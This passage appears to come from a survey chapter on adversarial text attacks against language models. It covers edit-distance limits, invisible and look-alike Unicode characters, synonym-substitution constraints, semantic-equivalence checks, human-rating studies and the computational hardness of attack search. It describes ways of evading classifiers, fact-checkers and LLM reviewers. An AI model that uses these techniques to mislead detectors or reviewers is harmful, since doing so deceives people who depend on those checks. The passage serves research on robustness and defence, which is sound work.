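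Some studies restrict the search to part of the ball. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe five rules from earlier work that are meant to keep each word recognisable. The search may not change a word's first or last character, change the same word twice, change words of fewer than four characters, or use anything except lowercase English letters. These rules forbid changing "not" to "now" but still allow changing "likes" to "lies". With the rules in place, Charmer's success rate against an ordinary BERT classifier on film reviews fell only from 100% to 96.7%, and the average distance rose from 1.47 edits to 1.86.

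### Edits that a reader cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, had 143,859 characters in 2021. Some of them look the same as others, and some don't appear on the screen at all. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to use them:

- inserting invisible characters, such as the zero-width space;
- replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, known as homoglyphs;
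- adding control characters that display the text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it;
- inserting a visible character followed by a backspace, which removes it from the display but not from the stored text.

"Bad Characters" counts each invisible character, look-alike, deletion or reordering as one unit of its perturbation budget, although they differ in edit distance. An invisible character adds one character and a look-alike replaces one, while a deletion adds two (a character and a backspace) and a reordering adds ten. A budget of five can therefore mean five changed characters or fifty added ones.

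Single changes of this kind were enough to mislead commercial systems at the time. When Boucher and colleagues replaced an "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, Google Translate rendered the name in Russian as "father". In another example, inserting five zero-width spaces reduced the probability that a model assigned to "contradiction" from 99.8% to 0.3%. They also tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, trying to make it give each of its three possible answers. About a third of these attempts would succeed without any change, since one of the three targets is the answer the model already gives. With up to five changes allowed, as many as 80% succeeded.

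Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight models that Boucher and colleagues tested. They think that either the tokenizers discarded these characters or the models had been trained on text containing them. If a tokenizer discards them, adding several to the text leaves the model's input unchanged, which is the opposite of the "assembly" case.

The models date from 2021 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters still survived transmission by text message and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four methods to source code given to GPT models.

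A low limit on edits poorly describes attacks that use invisible characters, because a reader will not notice many invisible characters any more than a few. Boucher and colleagues put 1,000 of them in the title of their paper. They also found that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. Adding 250 invisible characters put the query at an edit distance of 250 without changing how it looked, and the search then returned no results.

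The alphabet also determines which edits count. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use only the characters that already occur in each dataset, between 55 and 233, so a model can be 1-robust in their sense and still fail when an edit introduces a Cyrillic letter. With all of Unicode as the alphabet, the 50-character text would have up to 14.5 million one-edit variants instead of 2,828, and many would look like the original. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect. Inserting one of these at any of the 51 possible positions in the 50-character text gives 6,630 variants that should look the same as the original.

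It is usually easier to clean the text before it reaches the model. A program can delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes with their common forms, and store the text in the order it appears on screen. Unicode can encode "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and standard normalisation makes the two identical. If two texts are the same after cleaning, the distance between them is zero and the model gives the same answer because its input is the same.

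A multilingual system can't always clean text by deleting invisible characters, because some of them affect how letters join in some scripts. A complete list of look-alikes is also hard to compile. Boucher and colleagues also tried displaying the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes, but recognition errors lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2%.

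### What a bound on edits can rule out

Edit distance has practical advantages over measures of meaning. It is exact, takes little compute, and needs no second model whose errors could affect the result. Research groups that agree on the unit, the alphabet and the cleaning rules will always compute the same number. The set of texts within a given distance is also finite and simple to define, which makes it possible to prove that a model gives the same answer for all of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in 2025 for small classifiers at distances 1 and 2.

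If a model is 2-robust at a text, no typing mistake of up to two characters from the chosen alphabet can change its answer there. That covers a doubled letter, a missing space and two swapped letters. This guarantee is useful because Charmer needed fewer than two edits on average to mislead BERT on most of the datasets. However, a model that correctly changes its answer when "not" becomes "now" isn't 1-robust at that text, so the share of texts at which a model is robust can understate how well it handles real mistakes.

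The guarantee doesn't cover most ordinary rewordings. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five character edits, so the result lies outside the ball of radius 2, as do nearly all rewordings of a whole sentence. A radius large enough to include them would also include a vast number of texts with different meanings.

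## Similarity and sameness of meaning

If a search limits only the number of characters changed, allowing "movie" to replace "film" also allows every other five-character change. The search therefore needs a limit on how much the meaning can change. Most studies set this limit with embeddings, by measuring the angle between the vectors of two words or two texts.

### Comparing two words

The cosine of the angle between vectors u and v is

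cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real word vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose "film" is (1, 2, 2), "movie" is (2, 3, 6) and "picture" is (6, 2, 3). Their lengths are 3, 7 and 7, so the cosines are

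film and movie: (1·2 + 2·3 + 2·6) / (3·7) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

film and picture: (1·6 + 2·2 + 2·3) / (3·7) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76

If a search requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between word vectors, it may replace "film" with either "movie" or "picture". With a threshold of 0.9, it may use "movie" but not "picture", even though "picture" can also mean a film. TextFooler, the synonym-replacement search from 2019, used 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 after asking people which swaps would preserve a sentence's meaning. Some papers set a maximum Euclidean distance instead. For vectors u and v of length 1, the two rules are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). A cosine of at least 0.9 therefore means a distance of at most about 0.45.

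Ordinary word vectors reflect which words occur near each other, so "good" and "bad", which appear in similar sentences, have similar vectors. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which are trained further to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well the cosine between these vectors separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cosine scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms of the word in a different sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored 0.433, which is worse than chance. A higher threshold therefore favours changes of word ending over real synonyms. The change from "film" to "films" that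 caused BERT's error came from a search with the threshold at 0.9.

The problem with senses is that each word in such a table has one vector, whatever the sentence. In the review "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee accept "commend" as a replacement but not "urge", which fits only another sense of "recommend". They examined 4,140 news texts altered by PWWS, a search that takes replacements from the lexical database WordNet. Of the 26,600 replaced words, 20.2% had become synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% synonyms in the wrong sense. Searches that take candidates from word vectors or BERT's guesses had even fewer synonyms to choose from. Of 30 candidates for a word, an average of 0.22 were right-sense synonyms when the candidates came from counter-fitted vectors, and 0.08 when BERT filled in a blank.

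These counts probably overstate how bad the replacements are. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify each word's sense, and its mistakes affect the figures. Most of the 30 candidates had no relation to the original word in WordNet, and nobody checked how many would still suit the sentence.

### Comparing two sentences

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one vector of fixed length, so that the cosine can take context into account. Many attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, released in 2018. On a standard set of sentence pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings, and a version of BERT trained for the purpose reached 0.865. Attacks have used thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.85 with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Thresholds for different encoders are not comparable, since one encoder may score the same pairs higher than another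 does.

The length of the text affects the similarity score. For example, suppose a sentence vector only counts how often each word occurs. If a search replaces one word in a text of ten different words with an unrelated word, the vectors before and after have a cosine of 9/10. With forty different words, the cosine is 39/40. A fixed threshold therefore allows more replacements in a longer text. TextFooler compares only a window of 15 words around each replacement, which removes the effect of length but not the problem that most of the compared words are still the same.

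Chiang and Lee tested how the Universal Sentence Encoder scores texts after word replacements. They replaced between one and ten words in news texts, at positions where TextFooler had changed words, using one kind of replacement at a time, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words. Even with random common words, the average cosine similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and the scores for different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing whole texts instead of windows of text raised the scores further. Other encoders behaved similarly. Chiang and Lee attribute this to training that seldom requires encoders to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

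BERTScore compares two texts token by token. It uses contextual vectors, which a language model computes after attention has mixed in the rest of the sentence. Each token of the original is paired with the most similar token of the new text. The version that Guo and colleagues use is

R(x, x′) = Σ_i w_i · max_j (v_i · v′_j)

Here v_i and v′_j are the contextual vectors, scaled to length 1, and the weights w_i are larger for rarer tokens and add up to 1. Suppose the original is "great film", with weights of 0.3 for "great" and 0.7 for "film", and the new text is "great movie". If the similarity is 0.95 between the two occurrences of "great" and 0.90 between "film" and "movie", the score is 0.3 · 0.95 + 0.7 · 0.90 = 0.915.

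BERTScore is differentiable, so Guo and colleagues can add 1 − R to the loss as a penalty, where R is the recall version of the score. R measures only how well each token of the original matches a token in the changed text. If a search inserts "not", every original token still has its counterpart, so R drops only as much as the new word changes the vectors of the tokens around it.

### Perplexity as a check on fluency

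A text can be close to the original in meaning but badly written. Many studies check for this with perplexity, which they compute from the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

If a text has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. More predictable text has lower perplexity.

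Perplexity depends only on the new text, so it can't detect a change of meaning. "24 = 3p" is as fluent as "24 = 2p". A low limit on perplexity also rejects names, technical terms and unusual but correct phrasing.

Grammar checkers are an alternative, and Morris and colleagues added one, LanguageTool, to their stricter search. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool by taking 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and putting an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. It found an average of 0.97 errors per text. The examples from the stricter search often contained wrong verb forms, because the high cosine thresholds favoured changes of word ending and LanguageTool missed many of the resulting mistakes.

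### Why similar texts can have different answers

Liang and colleagues argue that similarity is the wrong requirement. They give the example of two nearly identical questions, one containing "24 = 2p" and the other "24 = 3p", whose answers are 12 and 8.

Cosine similarity between word-count vectors can rank a question with a changed number above a faithful rewording. The original question, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", has ten different words, counting the equals sign. Nine of them also appear in the version with 3p, so the cosine is 0.90. The faithful rewording, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", has twelve words, with "p" occurring twice. Its dot product with the original is 9, and the lengths of the vectors are √10 and √14, so the cosine is 9/√140, or about 0.76. No similarity threshold can accept the rewording and reject the version with 3p, because the version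 with 3p scores higher.

A trained encoder measures similarity better than word counting does, since it can learn that "doubling" and "2p" are related. But tests by Chiang and Lee show that word overlap still dominates the scores when only a few words differ. In most sentences, the right answer depends on a few words, such as numbers, names, negations, "only" or "before", and a similarity score gives these little more weight than the rest.

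Searches find these words because changing them easily changes the model's answer. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in the film review "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT's answer switched from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack in the study, but BERT's new answer is a reasonable reading of the new text.

### When a search exploits the encoder

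A search tries many candidates and keeps the ones that pass the similarity threshold and change the model's answer. If the encoder overrates the similarity of some candidates, the search is likely to keep them, because a text whose meaning has changed is also more likely to get a different answer. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) uses its title phrase for texts that expose an error in the encoder instead of the attacked model. In one example, the model has to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. The search changes the first sentence to "Two women are standing down". The model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93.

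To measure this weakness, Morris attacked the similarity measures directly, using a search that replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score above a threshold. Morris then compared this attack's success with that of an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier, over a range of thresholds. The resulting number, between 0 and 1, is higher if many synonym attacks succeed at thresholds that still block antonym attacks. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730 and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590, with the encoder scoring higher for all nine combinations of dataset and model.

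BERTScore had done better than the encoder at telling synonym swaps from antonym swaps in a fixed set of sentences, scoring 0.710 against 0.635, where 0.5 is chance. A measure that does well on a fixed test may therefore not withstand a search. Morris also suggests that the results may differ because BERTScore is better for changes of one or two words and the encoder for larger ones.

At any threshold, synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks. Morris infers that most published adversarial examples probably show genuine errors by the attacked model. But the antonym search couldn't find synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, which made up three quarters of the PWWS replacements that Chiang and Lee counted. The comparison therefore probably underestimates how often the encoder is at fault.

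### Defining semantic equivalence

Two texts are semantically equivalent if each entails the other and both call for the same answer. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two are similar but not equivalent. Questions are neither true nor false, so a practical test for them is whether they have the same correct answers.

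Liang and colleagues turn this into five conditions. The two prompts must entail each other, and the new one must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. These conditions overlap, but the others don't imply the last one. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it changes the correct answer when the task is to date the English. An unchanged answer isn't enough on its own. In "36 = 3p", p is again 12, but the equation is different, so a model that gets it wrong has failed at a different problem.

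Some tasks need entailment in only one direction. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that rewrite false claims to get them past a fact-checking model. The rewrite may add detail as long as the original false claim can still be recovered from it. In one example, the false claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. GPT-4.1's rewrite attributes the 2010 date to insider reports and counts as valid. The rewrite by Mistral 7B, a smaller model, gives the year as 2007 and adds that filming took place in 2005. The fact-checker no longer rejects this version, but the original false claim can't be recovered from it.

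A strict reader could dispute the valid example and say that GPT-4.1 weakened the claim, because a report that something happened doesn't entail that it happened. Defining equivalence for a task includes deciding how to treat reporting phrases.

### Checking equivalence with models

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Running it in both directions tests whether each text entails the other. For long sentences, a single prediction can miss a changed detail, so Cen and colleagues first split the claim into small facts. Each consists of a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as a date or a negation. An entailment model then checks whether each original fact follows from some part of the rewrite, and fixed rules compare dates, quantities and words such as "only". They treat a rewrite as invalid if any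 original fact is missing.

This procedure agreed with two experts' labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. It accepted 210 rewrites, 40 of which the experts considered invalid, and rejected 10 that they considered valid. When Cen and colleagues left out the splitting step and judged each claim as a whole, agreement fell to 69.5%.

Language models can also judge whether a rewording is valid, using a definition given in their instructions. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this on queries for a model that marks the part of an image a query describes. They labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries by hand and compared their labels with the judgements of two language models. With simple instructions, Qwen3 32B accepted nearly every valid rewording, but more than half of the rewordings it accepted were invalid.

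Some of its mistakes were rewordings that read like riddles. One replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish but spreads over the plate, which could also describe oil or dressing. Detailed instructions with examples helped a little. Two filters helped more. One rejected any change to capital letters or final punctuation, and the other required a sentence-encoder cosine of at least 0.825. A cosine threshold can thus help remove rambling rewordings, even though it can't establish equivalence.

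In the table below, precision is the share of rewordings accepted by the check that people also accept, and recall is the share of valid rewordings that the check accepts.

| Texts | Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Split into facts, then entailment | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| False claims | Same check without splitting | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Image queries | Qwen3, simple instructions | 0.48 | 0.96 |
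| Image queries | Qwen3, detailed instructions and filters | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Image queries | Llama 3.1 Nemotron, simple instructions and filters | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The definitions differ between the two sets of texts, so we can't tell from the table whether entailment models are better than language-model judges. Zinkovich and colleagues count a rewording as invalid if it changes a capital letter or the final full stop. This rule has nothing to do with meaning, and it explains part of the judges' low precision. Their judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

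Precision matters more than recall in an adversarial search, because accepting an invalid rewording can add a false success to the results, while rejecting a valid one only removes one candidate. Liang and colleagues simplify the judge's task by giving it the correct answer to the original question, so it only has to check whether that answer is still correct after the rewording.

### Asking people about word replacements

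Researchers measure the automatic checks against human judgements, but these depend on the question asked. Morris and colleagues found that people asked how "similar" two texts are give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per combination of attack and dataset, and required an average of 4 ("agree").

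Judges gave TextFooler's texts an average rating of 3.28, and those from an earlier attack, a genetic algorithm, 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common rating.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would produce acceptable ratings, and settled on a cosine of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences encoded with a BERT-based encoder. The average rating rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on three datasets of reviews, and the attack success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8% across five datasets. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Removing only that threshold raised the success rate to 52.9–87.1%, while removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9–45.0%.

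Some of the successes lost under the stricter search may have been valid, because a word threshold of 0.9 also excludes good synonyms, as in the case of "picture". *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) offers some evidence that valid successes exist. People replaced words by hand, with instructions to keep the text natural and its sentiment unchanged, and still misled the model 49% of the time. This figure could be too high, because they may not always have followed the instructions.

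The largest study of readers is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered with nine word-replacement attacks. Readers gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. Because readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the often quoted figure that 28% of altered texts change class includes a good deal of ordinary disagreement.

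Readers agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time on text altered by BAE and CLARE, which choose replacements with a language model. That rate is close to guessing. They agreed 85.9% of the time on text altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from their agreement on the original text.

Readers suspected a computer of changing 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they could identify about half of them. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated as unclear and 25.5% of those they rated as very clear. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they labelled the text correctly.

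*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) defines adversarial closeness as how similar the original and altered text appear to a reader. Readers saw the two side by side, with the changed words in colour, and rated them from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). TextFooler's versions of 1,800 customer reviews averaged 2.82, and readers rated fewer than 10% very close.

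Tonni and colleagues looked at three kinds of odd change: changed names, such as "porcelain" for "china" in cables "from the us and china"; wrong word forms; and foreign words, such as the French "lois" for "bill". Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, with an average of 3.12, and the three kinds together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

Tonni and colleagues then added rules against all three and applied them to the 449 texts with the worst scores, 4 and 5. New ratings were better for 247 of them. Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without the rules. Most texts had only one rating, and where three people rated the same text, they all agreed just 7% of the time. With ratings this inconsistent, many of the worst scores will improve by chance when the texts are rated again, and Tonni and colleagues did not have readers rate the unchanged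 texts again for comparison.

All of these results concern attacks from 2018 to 2021 on small classifiers such as BERT. Even the 2025 study by Tonni and colleagues examines an attack from 2019. The results are mainly useful as history and as a warning that success rates can be misleading.

### Rewrites by language models

Language models write fluent text, so strange words and grammatical mistakes no longer reveal most bad examples. A rewrite may now read well but drop or correct the detail that mattered. Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false claims in five ways each. They report the ordinary attack success rate, which counts every rewrite that the fact-checker no longer rejects, and a second rate, which counts only those that also preserve the original claim.

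In the most extreme case, rewrites succeeded for 294 of 375 claims (78.40%), but only one of those rewrites was valid (0.27% of all claims). The method tells the model to remove or weaken details of the claim, so a low rate of valid rewrites was to be expected. The result still shows that an ordinary success rate can be far higher than the rate of successful rewrites that are also valid. Neither perplexity nor sentence similarity would have revealed that most of these rewrites were invalid.

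Language models can also preserve meaning when the search requires it. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a search that rewords abstracts of scientific papers to influence the scores a language model gives them as a reviewer. Three doctoral students rated 64 abstracts for sameness of meaning from 0 to 2. The reworded abstracts scored about as well as ordinary paraphrases, while those from PAIR, a method with no explicit limit on meaning, scored substantially worse. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that invalid rewrites result more from how researchers set up the search than from models being unable to preserve meaning.

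The simplest remedy is to count only valid examples in the success rate. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the term "real attack success rate" for the share of inputs where the attack succeeds and people judge that the meaning is preserved. If a search succeeds on 80 of 100 inputs and people accept 50 of the results as preserving the meaning, the real rate is 50%. Human checks are expensive, so studies usually check a sample and estimate the rest.

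### Whether odd but understandable text should count

Chiang and Lee conclude that examples with wrong or ungrammatical replacements are unsuitable for measuring a model's vulnerability because they are not reasonable inputs. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, take the opposite view for security research. They argue that it should start from what real attackers want, and they propose simple rule-based changes that imitate those attackers. A spammer doesn't mind if the recipient notices odd spelling, as long as the message gets through and can be understood. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also accepts visible errors when the purpose is to make a model more robust.

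The disagreement narrows if one separates perturbations that change the correct answer from those that only make the wording odd. If the correct answer has changed, the model may not have made a mistake, and the example is invalid for any purpose. This objection is strong for BAE and CLARE, because people who read their texts did little better than guessing when judging the sentiment.

It is weaker for TextFooler on reviews. Readers suspected alteration in 61.5% of its texts but still recognised the sentiment nearly as often as in the originals. In one film review from Morris and colleagues, replacing "some clever bits" with "some clever smithereens" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The new wording is unnatural, but the reviewer's opinion is as clear as before, so the model did make an error. However, a review usually expresses the same opinion after losing a few details,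 while losing even one may change the meaning of an arithmetic question.

How much such an error matters depends on the use. It is a weakness in a spam filter, because spammers can write whatever works. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that it matters less in a fake news detector if readers who notice the odd wording stop believing the story. An error on "clever smithereens" is also poor evidence of how often an assistant will fail ordinary users, because they are unlikely to write that phrase.

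## Why searching over text is hard

A bound on edits or on changes in meaning limits which texts a search may consider, but it usually leaves far too many to try. If an attacker can fill 20 positions with any tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years.

Even if only synonyms are allowed, there can be too many texts to search. If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For 20 words with five synonyms each, this is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts, which would take about 116,000 years to check at a thousand per second. If the search may change at most three words, there are 147,350 texts, which take about two and a half minutes. With a limit of ten words, it takes about 70 years. The number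 of texts within a given edit distance of the original grows in a similar way as that distance increases.

### Gradients and the gaps between tokens

A search over text can't simply follow the gradient, as a search over images can, because a small step from the embedding of a token such as "film" almost never lands on another token's embedding. An optimiser can round the result to the nearest token, but that may be "film" again or a token with a very different effect on the loss.

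A relaxation, such as the one Guo and colleagues use, gives the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings, for example half "film" and half "movie". The model can process this mixture even though it doesn't correspond to any text a user could type.

The search would be easy if the effects of separate edits added up. An attacker could test every replacement separately, keep the best one for each word, and make the changes with the largest effects. For 20 words with five synonyms each, this takes 100 runs of the model. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that this method finds the best combination when a linear estimate replaces the real score. With the real score, the effect of one edit can depend on the others.

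### Edits that work only together

Suppose a model correctly classifies the review "A warm and funny film" as positive, and a search may change up to two words. Each word has one permitted replacement: "tender" for "warm", "droll" for "funny" and "flick" for "film". The model treats either "warm" or "funny" as sufficient evidence of praise, so removing just one of them has little effect. The margin loss, which is positive when the model is wrong, might be as follows:

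| Words changed | Margin loss |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| "warm" | −0.8 |
| "funny" | −0.9 |
| "film" | −0.5 |
| "warm" and "film" | −0.3 |
| "funny" and "film" | −0.4 |
| "warm" and "funny" | +0.3 |

Greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it, and then makes the best second change. Here it starts with "film", adds "warm" and stops at −0.3. The attack fails because the only pair of changes that works doesn't include the best single change.

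Beam search keeps several texts at each step instead of one. *BeamAttack* (2023) describes greedy search as a beam search of width one. A beam of width two keeps the versions with "flick" (−0.5) and "tender" (−0.8), tries a second change on each, and finds "A tender and droll film" at +0.3. But if a fourth edit had scored −0.7 alone, it would have replaced "tender" in the beam, and the search would have missed the combination of "tender" and "droll".

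Abad Rocamora and colleagues rank the positions in a text again after every edit because of interactions of this kind. These interactions also affect measured success rates. Yoo and colleagues compared searches that replaced words in Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms to mislead BERT. Greedy search succeeded on 63.2% of the reviews, beam search with a width of eight on 67.3%, and particle swarm optimisation, which maintains and recombines 60 texts, on 74.9%. All three had the same permitted texts to choose from, so greedy search missed a text that would have misled BERT for at least 11.7% of the reviews. The swarm needed about 20 times as many queries per success.

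### What the hardness proofs show

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the word replacements that give a chosen label the highest score is NP-hard for classifiers in general. In their setup, a text has n words, each with at most k − 1 possible replacements, and the attacker may change at most m words. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm that solved every case of the attacker's problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of n, could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which would show that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, so the result rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

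The proof recasts subset sum, a known hard problem, as an attack. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, the list could be 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the target 10. Each number becomes a word whose vector contains that number, and each word has one replacement whose vector is zero. The model adds up the vectors, and the loss is the squared distance between the sum and 10. The attacker tries to minimize this loss, which is zero when "5" and "6" are replaced, leaving 3 + 7. Greedy search starts with a sum of 21, replaces "7" and then either "3" or "5", and gets stuck at a sum of 11 or 9, where no single change lowers the loss.

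A relaxation that allows fractional replacements makes this example trivial, because replacing all of "7" and two thirds of "6" leaves 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. But text cannot contain two thirds of a replacement, and rounding up to replace all of "6" leaves 3 + 5 = 8.

Lei and colleagues state that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers. They write the objective as a maximum, but their proof requires the smallest distance, so it shows that minimising a convex function over word replacements is NP-hard. A convex function has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck, so gradient methods minimise it well when the inputs can vary continuously. The difficulty here comes entirely from the discrete choice of words. The proof also allows any number of words to change. With a fixed limit, such as three, trying every combination takes polynomial time, although it may still be slow.

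*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The problem is to decide whether any text placed in front of a question can bring the loss on a given answer below a given value. If the length of the added text may grow only polynomially with that of the answer, the problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even for a single question and answer. The added text doesn't have to be close to any original text or even make sense.

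Both results concern the worst case. Yu and colleagues construct a special transformer for each logic puzzle they translate into a prompt search, and a model trained on ordinary text may be much easier to attack. Subset sum can be solved quickly when the numbers are small, by filling in a table like the one for edit distance. Even if P ≠ NP, the proofs rule out only a polynomial-time method that works in every case, so there may still be methods that usually find a failure.

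In practice, finding some failure can be very easy. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT on film reviews by replacing words. Each replacement had to come from the 50 nearest words, with no other limits on meaning or grammar. Greedy search succeeded on every review. Picking replacements at random and keeping those that helped succeeded on 98.7%, with an average of only 16 queries.

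### When greedy search is nearly optimal

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if further edits have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score that an attack can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if adding a word x to a set X helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set Y that contains X:

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

Suppose f is submodular and the attack may change m words. The gap is the difference between the best reachable score and the current one. Adding all m words of the best set would close it. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of these words separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one word closes 1/m of it. Greedy search picks the word that helps most, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, the share that remains is at most

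(1 − 1/m)^m < 1/e ≈ 0.37

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score. The guarantee is stronger with few edits, at 75% for two and 65% for ten.

The loss in the film review example above isn't submodular. Changing "funny" raises it by 0.1 in the original text but by 1.1 after "warm" has been changed. Greedy search raised the loss by 0.7 out of a possible 1.3, or 54%, below the 75% that submodularity would guarantee. Even 75% of the possible rise would have left the margin at about −0.03 and the answer unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model fails. It also assumes that the search can compute f(S). If words have several possible replacements, this requires finding the best combination of replacements for all the words in S.

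Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of text, keeps each filter's highest value and takes a weighted sum of these values. The proof leaves out the softmax and requires that the windows don't overlap and that no output weight is negative. It also considers only replacements that don't lower any filter's value. Returns then diminish because a second strong match for a filter adds only the amount by which it exceeds the first.

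The condition on replacements excludes cases like the film review. If "warm" and "funny" match a filter for praise equally well, removing either word alone leaves the filter's highest value unchanged, but removing both lowers it.

The second classifier is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. The proof assumes that this state is a single number, that the weights applied to it are positive, and that the activation function is non-decreasing and concave, meaning it never gets steeper as its input grows. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had a state of 512 numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

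Neither theorem covers transformers. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on them may be approximately submodular but leave the question to future work. Similar success rates for greedy and broader searches would be only weak evidence for this, because a search can succeed without getting close to the highest possible loss.

### Token sequences that no text produces

A search that edits tokens directly can end with a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the search chooses the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy". But the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the model receives tokens that the search never tested.

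Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of their tokens changed when converted to text and back, and that the attacks generally still worked. They calculated all their results after this conversion. The problem can be worse when a search adds text to a prompt. If the prompt ends in "net" and the addition begins with "work", the tokenizer may merge them into "network", which a check of the addition alone would miss. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed earlier checks could not be produced by any text. The solution is to convert the whole input to text and tokenize it again before counting a success.

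### Constraints that split the search space

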